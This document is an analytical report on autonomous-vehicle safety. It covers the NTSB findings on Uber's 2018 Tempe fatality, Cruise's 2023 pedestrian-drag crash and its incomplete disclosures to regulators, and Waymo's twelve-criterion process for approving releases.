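The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber ATG: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and insufficient oversight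 by Arizona's transport department.

Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. According to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality*, Uber had moved test cars there after a dispute with California over permits. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 order allowed testing without an application. His second order, on 1 March 2018, required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car. Uber always had someone in the car, so it did not file one. Ducey had also set up an oversight committee, which met twice. IEEE Spectrum reported that neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies.

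Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. He did not change the rules for other companies, and when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, they could still test in the state the way Uber had.

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations out that December:

- Arizona should require an application that explains how the developer will manage crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit.
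- NHTSA should make its voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory for companies testing on public roads, and evaluate them.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, should urge other states to adopt the same kind of review.
- Uber ATG should finish building a safety management system, a formal company-wide method for finding and controlling risks.

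Federal rules on reporting such crashes did not arrive until 2021.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

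The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg also criticised Uber but stressed that Vasquez knew the phone rule and that pedestrians have some responsibility for their own safety.

The case against Vasquez is strong. She had trained for three weeks, she knew phones were forbidden, and her one assigned task at that moment was to watch the road. She also told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show she had not.

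If Uber had put somebody else in the seat that night, Herzberg might well have lived. But the company would have gone on running cars that could not anticipate someone crossing away from a crosswalk, each with a lone supervisor it seldom checked. Even with so few checks, it had already caught 18 others using phones. Its policy made using a phone at the wheel a firing offence, yet it dismissed only nine of them and retrained the rest. Any one of three safeguards would probably have made Vasquez's lapse less dangerous: a colleague beside her, an alarm for inattention or Volvo's braking switched on. Her conduct explains why the crash happened that evening, but Uber's choices made a crash of this kind likely sooner or later. A company deciding whether it is ready to test controls those choices and should expect conduct like hers.

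### The return to the road and the sale

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing on 20 December, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and without passengers. Two employees now rode in every car, a camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's automatic braking stayed on.

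Uber's updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for the possibility that people might cross anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second wait and let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the wait, but it had tested this only at low speed, where false alarms may be less of a problem.

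Uber ATG also set up a safety department separate from its development and testing teams, hired experienced safety managers, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It expected its safety management system to take until 2024. In August 2020 it promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

None of this produced a good self-driving car. Efrati reported in The Information that after five years and about $2.5 billion, the car could not drive more than half a mile without encountering a problem. That assessment came from an email in which another manager urged Khosrowshahi to act "before a disaster befalls us". In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora.

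## Why did Cruise lose its permits?

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Three weeks earlier, a human driver in a Nissan had hit a woman in San Francisco, thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The DMV said it suspended the permits because it doubted that Cruise's cars could respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian, and because Cruise had failed to disclose that the car had dragged her.

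Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents to find out what the company had told officials. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, studied the car. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC in January 2024. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines the reports' timelines and draws the safety lessons that both firms had left out of their scope.

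### Was Cruise ready?

In September 2023 Cruise claimed that its cars had 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers would have over the same distance. The human figure came from a study by researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, working with Cruise and GM, that covered 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Those drivers had about 65 collisions per million miles, and Cruise's cars had 23 in their first million. The company also claimed 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main cause, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

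This was a relatively good human benchmark because it came from the same city and the same kind of work, and it included small bumps that never reach a police report. Chance can't explain the headline difference, since 23 collisions fit a true rate of roughly 15 to 35 per million miles, which is below the human rate. The 94% claim has much weaker evidence, because a 94% reduction from at most 65 collisions leaves at most four.

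The comparison had other weaknesses. Cruise and GM helped produce the benchmark that Cruise's cars then beat. Cruise's 2022 permit for paid driverless rides also limited those rides to part of the city, speeds of up to 30 mph and the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., while ride-hail drivers work throughout the city at all hours.

More importantly, a collision rate doesn't measure what a car does after it hits something. The 2 October crash would have counted as one collision in Cruise's statistics, with another driver as the main cause, and would barely have changed them.

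The October crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. By the 3/n rule, a clean record of that length is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6 pedestrian injuries per million miles. The national rate of reported injuries, for everyone on the road, is about 0.77 per million miles.

Cruise's cars also got a lot of human help. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that remote staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. Both figures could be right, because a remote session may last only seconds. A car that requests help when its software is uncertain is safer than one that proceeds anyway. But the crash rate then measures the cars and the staff together, so a company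 that adds cars faster than staff can't assume the rate will stay the same.

The same month, The Intercept reported on internal documents in which Cruise staff worried that the cars might not take extra care around children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still hit it with its side mirror at 28 mph. Staff had also concluded from simulations that they could not rule out a driverless car striking a child. Cruise replied that it treated children as its highest safety priority. No company can rule out such a collision, so the staff's conclusion means little without a limit on the acceptable risk. The mirror strike is harder to excuse, because the car had detected the dummy.

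Regulators were meanwhile letting Cruise grow. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, chiefly because stalled robotaxis blocked traffic and emergency crews. Within two days a line of stopped Cruise cars had clogged streets in North Beach. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Cruise car's passenger was hurt. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

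### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street. When the light turned green, both set off across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
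| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops there, with oncoming traffic blocking her way | Rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Cruise's software stops tracking her reliably | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software detects something in the road and orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
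| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software notices that one wheel is turning out of step with the others and orders a stop | Falling |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But Koopman argues that accelerating towards her may have broken California's rule on pedestrians in crosswalks, and that it left less time to deal with surprises. The software also predicted that her path and the Nissan's might meet, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not what would happen if the Nissan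 hit her.

A human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit the pedestrian too, though perhaps at a lower speed. Exponent estimated that a human driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed just over a second to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact. A car that treated the Nissan's collision with her as an emergency would have had 2.1 seconds to decide, and software doesn't need two seconds to react. This fits poorly with Exponent's conclusion that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. Koopman goes further and says the car had time to stop even if it responded only when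 she landed in its lane. On Exponent's figures, that is true only if the car responded instantly, because she landed exactly 0.78 seconds before impact.

Koopman also complains that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison. In his account, Exponent excused the car for accelerating towards a pedestrian because the car's predictions were so good, but compared it to an ordinary human driver when it failed to react to a collision a few feet away.

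### Why did the car move again?

Exponent traced the drag to how the software located the impact. The software used the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

After a frontal collision with a person, the software would make an emergency stop and stay put. Its response to this side impact was milder, which was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software classified the car's position as unacceptable and searched for a better one. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving.

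In Tempe, Uber's software had kept changing its classification of Herzberg. Cruise's software also lost its classification of the woman, but Exponent found that this did not cause the drag. The system treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when it chose its response, and the car still drove off after hitting her.

The car stopped only because the woman's body was interfering with a wheel, which the software treated as a fault. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over.

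Several design choices could have prevented this. The simplest was to make the car wait after any collision that might involve a person until a remote worker had looked. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, when the car was already dragging her. Koopman suspects that Cruise avoided such a wait because of public anger over cars blocking traffic. The anger was reasonable, and a stopped car can delay an ambulance, but a rule that applied only after collisions would have added very few stoppages. The remote staff might still have misjudged the crash, since Cruise at first classed it as minor, though one remote worker later described seeing and hearing the bumps.

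The software could also have kept accounting for her after the sensors lost her. It had tracked her for more than 30 seconds before the Nissan struck her, and a person who disappears from the sensors after being hit a few feet away is still nearby. Cameras or other sensors covering the space beneath the car would have helped too. If the software had treated every impact with an uncertain location as frontal, the map error would have been harmless.

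Koopman thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons, and that a safety driver could have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian. He is inferring the motive, but the rest of his argument is persuasive. Uber's crash showed that a lone safety driver may fail to notice a pedestrian ahead, but even an inattentive driver would probably have noticed that the car had run over somebody.

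Exponent conceded that an alert human would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Within a month of the crash, on 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. It told NHTSA that the update would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

### What did Cruise know, and when?

Contractors knew the most that night. According to notes from Cruise's later interviews, one remote operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise seems not to have asked them about it until 10 October. At the scene, a contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos and saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. As instructed, he brought his phone to Cruise's offices instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel. He believed the instruction was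 meant to protect the woman's privacy. The photographs and videos reached a company database at 2:23 a.m.

Managers had a 14-second video that ended before the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. It showed that the Nissan had hit her first, which early news stories and a fire department statement had left out. Cruise had set up an online "war room" to find out what had happened and decide what to do, but Quinn Emanuel found that it soon focused almost entirely on correcting those stories. One government affairs executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Staff set aside the written plan for such incidents because it took too much manual work. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a statement blaming the Nissan. The people who wrote it did not yet know that the Cruise car had dragged her.

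A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the whole incident, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the war room channel that the car had stopped and then driven on for one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, and he replied that he believed so. The channel had 77 employees in it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the drag was discussed. During the meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged Vogt and five other leaders that the car had moved after the collision. Vogt responded by suggesting that they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful".

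At 6:45 the senior leaders discussed whether to correct the press statement. One attendee recalled that they decided Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. The head of communications, Aaron McLear, wanted to avoid another round of news coverage and later wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

Well into the afternoon, Cruise staff were still showing reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact and telling them that the car had stopped completely immediately after hitting the woman. CNBC, ABC News and others published this. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October whether the car had dragged her, Cruise did not answer. Forbes published the allegation the next day, and Cruise removed the false sentence about the stop from its briefing notes a week later.

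### What did it tell officials?

To its credit, Cruise contacted regulators within hours of the crash. At 9:05 a.m. on 3 October, a team met to prepare for a meeting with NHTSA. Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would need to explain it. The team wrote an explanation of why the car had moved. They planned to play the full video and, if somebody asked, give the explanation.

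| Time, 3 October | Officials | What Cruise showed them | Did anyone discuss the drag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | The full video, twice, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The full video, which kept freezing or going blank | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed; probably the full video, with connection problems | No |
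| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst swore that it did not | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, up to six times, without problems | Yes, after a fire official asked whether the car had moved again |

Wood played the video in all four video meetings, but his home internet connection failed during the first three. At the NHTSA meeting, he also paused the video after the impact to take questions and, according to at least two colleagues, never restarted it. Some officials at the DMV meeting reportedly looked away from the screen in shock.

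After an incident, Cruise's staff normally let the video "speak for itself", as they put it, which meant they didn't have to volunteer anything damaging. The last meeting showed that this could work when the video played properly. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the footage, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". But the approach depended on officials spotting the crucial seconds and asking about them, and it gave Cruise's staff no reason to speak up when the picture froze.

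The NHTSA meeting may have left officials with a false impression, not just incomplete information. During an explanation of why the car had stayed in place until rescuers arrived, Wood or an NHTSA official said that the last thing anyone would want was to move it with a pedestrian underneath. Attendees disagree about who said it first. The remark made sense as a comment on the rescue, but the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath, and nobody from Cruise said so.

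The DMV insists it saw a video ending at the first stop. All but one of Cruise's attendees remembered playing the full version, and a forensic search of Wood's computer did not settle which was played. When Cruise brought different footage to a meeting on 13 October, a DMV official asked for the nine-camera view they had seen before. This request fits Cruise's account but does not confirm it, because two of the shorter clips that ended before the drag also showed nine camera views. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played, or tried to play, the full video, and that the dispute is "beside the point" because nobody told the DMV about the drag.

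Cruise had several chances to correct this the same day, but nobody called the DMV. Shortly after the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that no regulator had really "clued in" to the car's movement after it rolled over the pedestrian. Another employee later recalled hearing that someone at the meeting had said they had "dodged a bullet". At 12:40 p.m. engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the drag and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

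Cruise did send NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed the written report that federal rules require within a day of such a crash. The report was supposed to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but it left out everything after the impact. A paralegal who did not know about the drag had drafted it, and Fenrick, who knew, was among those who approved it. The follow-up report after ten days repeated the omission and stated that there were no updates. Only the third report, in early November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. GM had pressed Cruise to be complete, but one of Cruise's lawyers had still argued that the detail was unnecessary.

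The way Cruise organized its response made all this more likely. More than 200 people passed through the war room, but nobody was in charge of what Cruise told the government, and different people attended different meetings. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he left the DMV briefing still unaware that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Vogt and West disbanded the war room that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash.

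### Did Cruise mean to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to three city agencies the day after the crash. A company trying to hide the drag from the DMV would probably not have shown it to officials who might tell the DMV. One agency apparently did tell the DMV, which said it had learned of the drag from another government body.

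This is a good argument that Cruise did not plan from the start to conceal the drag, but it applies much less to what people did after the morning meetings. By early afternoon, several employees knew or suspected that regulators had missed the most important fact about the crash, and they did not correct the misunderstanding. Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier intent to deceive. That is correct, but the employees could still have decided to stay silent after the meetings.

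Bryant Walker Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* gives reasons to read the findings with care. The law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and its report contains almost nothing about GM's role, even though Cruise corrected its account to NHTSA at GM's urging. The review was still unfinished, and some potential witnesses were unavailable after Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis, including even the number of cameras on the car. The firm also acknowledged that it had interviewed no regulators.

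Smith, a legal scholar, makes his firmest judgment about Cruise's statements to the press. He thinks Cruise clearly misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. The record supports him. The communications staff's first account was an honest mistake, but after the morning of 3 October senior members of the team knew that the car had moved again after stopping, and the team kept saying it had stayed where it stopped. Smith also worries that people will remember only that a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and forget the human driver who hit her and fled.

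Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions in January 2024 and apologised to the woman, its regulators, the media and the public. Ten months later, in a federal criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This was the report to NHTSA that left out that its car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel had blamed that omission mainly on lawyers who failed to understand the rules and supervise a paralegal. The admission is hard to reconcile with that mild explanation, although companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial.

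### What did the regulators decide?

The DMV lost patience with Cruise in mid-October. On 10 October it had asked for video of the whole event from all nine cameras. Cruise waited three days, then presented a nine-minute version without footage from the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the drag most clearly. It uploaded the full 45-second video only after officials objected. At a meeting on 16 October, officials accused Cruise of misleading them. A Highway Patrol official said Cruise had a duty to volunteer such information, and he later told a Cruise executive that his colleagues felt "punked".

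In its order of 24 October, the DMV wrote that Cruise's omission hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe, and so put the public at risk. This view is sensible, because the DMV could not reconstruct the crash on its own and was deciding at the time whether Cruise could expand. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the department also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information about its cars. On the morning of the order, Vogt phoned the DMV's director to plead for another solution, and asked whether the department wanted to suspend a permit over a crash that a human had started.

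The CPUC immediately followed by suspending Cruise's permit to carry passengers. In December it ordered the company to explain why it should not face a penalty. It said that Cruise had given it a full account only on 19 October, more than two weeks after the crash. Cruise had taken all 14 days allowed to answer a request for information, as it usually did, and its written answer described the car pulling out of the lane without mentioning the woman beneath it. The CPUC also objected to a blog post, published on the day of the suspension, in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with regulators.

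| Date | Action | Sum or scale |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise's cars behave around pedestrians | Four incidents |
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends driverless testing and deployment; CPUC suspends passenger service | Indefinite |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA that it is pausing driverless operation in every city | Whole driverless fleet |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall | 950 vehicles |
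| November and December 2023 | Vogt, the chief product officer, the head of communications and nine other staff leave; Cruise announces lay-offs | 24% of the workforce |
| June 2024 | CPUC approves a settlement for withholding information | $112,500, up from the $75,000 Cruise had offered |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a penalty for the incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits submitting a false report and enters a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back the charge while it meets their conditions | $500,000 |
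| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxi work | More than $10 billion spent since 2016 |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with what GM had spent. Fortune reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. The suspension cost far more, because it shut down Cruise's business in its home city and ended its plans to expand there.

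Koopman thinks Cruise's handling of the crash, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to close its service. That seems right about the timing, since the DMV acted only after it lost confidence in the company's account. But the DMV also based its order on the car's behaviour, and full disclosure on 3 October would have shown officials that the car drove off with a person underneath it. They might well have restricted the fleet anyway, as they had in August over a much less serious collision. An honest briefing would have given Cruise a better chance of a short suspension, with a software fix only weeks away.

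GM attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand a robotaxi business and to growing competition. By then, Cruise had gone more than a year without carrying a paying passenger in a driverless car, while Waymo kept adding riders.

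## How does Waymo decide that a release is ready?

Three papers by Waymo staff describe how the company approves a release. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, listed the company's test methods when its cars had covered only 74,000 driverless miles. Favarò and colleagues (2023) explained how Waymo builds a safety case from test results. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve readiness criteria and named the people who apply them.

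Waymo repeats this review for safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models, according to *Safe to Deploy*, its plain-language summary of the 2025 paper. Each review covers one release candidate, meaning a particular version of the hardware and software, on a particular vehicle, for a particular service.

### The twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
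| System safety | How faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse could cause harm, and whether engineers have dealt with every cause above a set level of risk |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each known weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the car and the service pass a test for every written requirement, and how risky the remaining gaps are |
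| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids crashes that other road users provoke, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | How many crashes of each severity to expect per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly, and how much this delays or endangers others |
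| Rules of the road compliance | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road user interactions | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria |
| High severity assessment | Whether the tests cover foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone, how the car performs in them, and how often new ones turn up |
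| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have resolved every escalated bug, judging each by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed and approved each remaining risk above "very low", and whether fixes are on schedule |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers once the cars are in service, and restrict or stop the fleet |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, while others, such as system safety and risk management, are mainly checks that engineers have done their work thoroughly. "Impeded progress" would cover stoppages like those of Cruise's cars in San Francisco. No criterion deals specifically with what a car does after it hits somebody, which is where Cruise's car failed badly, but system safety and the high severity assessment are broad enough to include it.

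### Collision avoidance

This test covers emergencies that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo applied it before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

The human benchmark, which Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is a computer model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard when it develops. Nobody drives this well all the time, because all real drivers look away sometimes. Waymo researchers tested the model in reconstructions of fatal crashes, where it replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake, and it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

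Engineers record most of the emergencies on a test track, using real cars and dummies, and build the more dangerous ones entirely in simulation. They put both the candidate software and the model through each situation and count the collisions and probable serious injuries. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and scores it on whichever works best, an advantage no human driver has. Waymo also gives the model faster reactions in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests harder for the candidate software to pass.

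The 2022 evaluation used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. The car had to do at least as well as the model in every group, so strong results around trucks could not make up for weak ones around pedestrians. It could still do worse than the model in individual scenarios. The candidate passed. In 2025 Favarò and colleagues wrote only that minimum scores vary between groups, so it is unclear whether the car must still match the model in all of them.

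The set may also leave out emergencies that the cars will face. Waymo checked it against 419 simulated collisions, which engineers had derived from moments when a safety driver took over during road tests. The set did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, even though Waymo was experienced and had searched systematically for emergencies. Of those 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. The engineers then added scenarios to fill the gaps.

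Interpreting the scores also takes judgement. In one group of pedestrian tests, the new software had more collisions than the previous version. Engineers found that it braked earlier and harder, whereas the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They considered the new behaviour more cautious, and the software still met the criterion, so they changed nothing. They may well have been right, but they left a worse safety test result uncorrected because they had a good explanation for it.

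### Predicted collision risk

The collision avoidance score can't be turned into a crash rate, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road. Waymo separately estimates the crash rate the candidate would have if it were already driving the public without a safety driver.

Part of the estimate comes from replaying recordings of past drives with the new software in control. Waymo also sends out cars with safety drivers, and whenever a driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done if left alone. For example, if a safety driver brakes for a cyclist who wobbles into the lane and the simulated car hits the cyclist, engineers estimate the severity and add the collision to the total. They combine these simulated collisions with real ones and near misses from testing and past service, then compare the rate at each level of severity with an adjusted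 benchmark for human drivers.

This is a reasonable answer to the problem that software changes faster than it can accumulate miles. But the result depends on what the simulated cyclist does next, and a real one might have swerved back or stopped. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a fair amount of uncertainty about how people would have reacted and about the human benchmark. They think an ordinary driving test is too low a bar, and so is avoiding the errors of drunk or distracted drivers. Waymo aims for the behaviour of "a nominal safe driver", which is still open to interpretation.

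The reviewers also consider how confident they can be in the comparison, whether the candidate is worse than earlier releases, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter. Favarò and colleagues don't say whether the car has to beat the human benchmark, or by how much.

### Rules of the road

Waymo's staff first identify the applicable traffic laws and translate them into testable requirements. The car must then reach a minimum score in each group of test scenarios. For some high-priority rules, Waymo also sets a target for how often the car may break the rule per mile or must succeed per encounter, and checks this on the road or in simulation. Finally, people review a sample of individual events.

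Whether failures are counted per mile or per encounter matters a lot for rare situations. A car that meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and illegally passes one in ten would break that law once every 50,000 miles. That rate may look tolerable beside other violations, but few parents would accept a 10% failure rate at school buses. Waymo uses both kinds of measure but doesn't publish which one it applies to each rule, or which rules it treats as high priority.

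### Field safety

The last criterion concerns what happens after a release. Webb and colleagues write that engineers are on call day and night and can take all or part of the fleet off the road. Employees, riders, suppliers and the public can report concerns, and a committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams decides how to respond. Uber ATG reportedly handled such reports far more slowly.

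Waymo also assesses the programme from time to time, and reviews whether its operations and incident staff can support what the new release will do. A release that adds freeways, for instance, needs staff who can deal with a car stranded on one. The company's ability to respond is therefore part of the release threshold, which is sensible because no test programme will find every failure before launch.

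### One candidate's path to approval

Suppose engineers propose a hypothetical release that would let the cars drive in denser fog.

1. Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who oversees the method behind it. Before the evaluation begins, the owners propose targets for the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff turns these into guidance, and the Safety Board approves it, with or without changes. In 2020 the board was made up of executives from safety, engineering and product.
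2. Engineers test the candidate. Collision avoidance testing alone takes several weeks. Waymo repeated the whole set in simulated light fog for San Francisco and Phoenix, and would presumably do something similar here.
3. Each owner writes a report on the candidate and presents it to the senior staff. The report also discusses how strong the evidence is.
4. The steering committee considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
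5. The Safety Board decides whether to approve the release and on what terms.

Setting the targets first protects against motivated reasoning, but it would protect better if different people set the targets and judged the results. The owner who recommends a target later reports on whether the car met it, and the same board approves both the target and the release. An owner who recommends a strict target may delay their colleagues. Waymo can also revise its targets between releases, and since it keeps them private, nobody outside would know if it had relaxed one.

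### Approval comes with limits

The board decides both whether and how to deploy the release. For the fog release, it could allow driving only in fog up to a certain density. It could also put the software on a few cars first, then extend it to the rest of the fleet and to other cities according to a plan written for that release. Extra monitoring during this period shows whether the cars are performing as the reviewers predicted.

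The board also caps the number of miles the fleet may drive. Expected harm is the crash rate multiplied by the distance, so a cap limits expected harm even when the crash rate is uncertain. Suppose the evidence shows only that the fleet will have at most one serious crash per million miles. With a cap of 500,000 miles, the expected number of serious crashes is at most 0.5, and Waymo learns more about the true rate before deciding whether to raise the cap. The cap doesn't reduce the risk that a pedestrian faces from each passing car.

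Finally, the board divides the mileage among cities. It might approve the same range of rainfall everywhere, but one city may get much more rain than another, or less predictable rain, and the company may have less experience there. Favarò and colleagues insist that the aim is not to put any city at a disadvantage.

In a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Waymo likewise said it judges readiness for one configuration, one operational design domain and "a given mileage scale". On this view, a car may be ready for a fleet of 100 but not for one of 5,000, even on the same streets. Uber and Cruise could have applied this idea before Robbie Miller urged Uber, and the California DMV urged Cruise, to shrink their fleets.

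These limits work because Waymo owns and operates its fleet. Webb and colleagues point out that a company selling cars to the public can't expand gradually in this way or correct problems as directly.

### Judgement instead of a total score

Waymo's committee and board weigh the twelve results by judgement because, in Favarò and colleagues' view, nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. No criterion formally outranks the others, but some count for more in practice, partly because Waymo treats a new criterion as background information until it has matured.

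Waymo seldom concludes from a single failing measure that the overall risk is unreasonable. But a single event can stop a release, as has happened at Waymo, and single events have also led the company to restrict cars already in service. The paper doesn't identify these events.

Reviewers who look at many kinds of evidence are more likely to notice a serious weakness that a single measure, such as Cruise's collision rate or Uber's miles per intervention, can miss. If the fog candidate had a lower predicted crash rate than its predecessor but failed to detect a child in one simulation, the crash rate would not reveal the failure, but an engineer reading the report might see it and stop the release.

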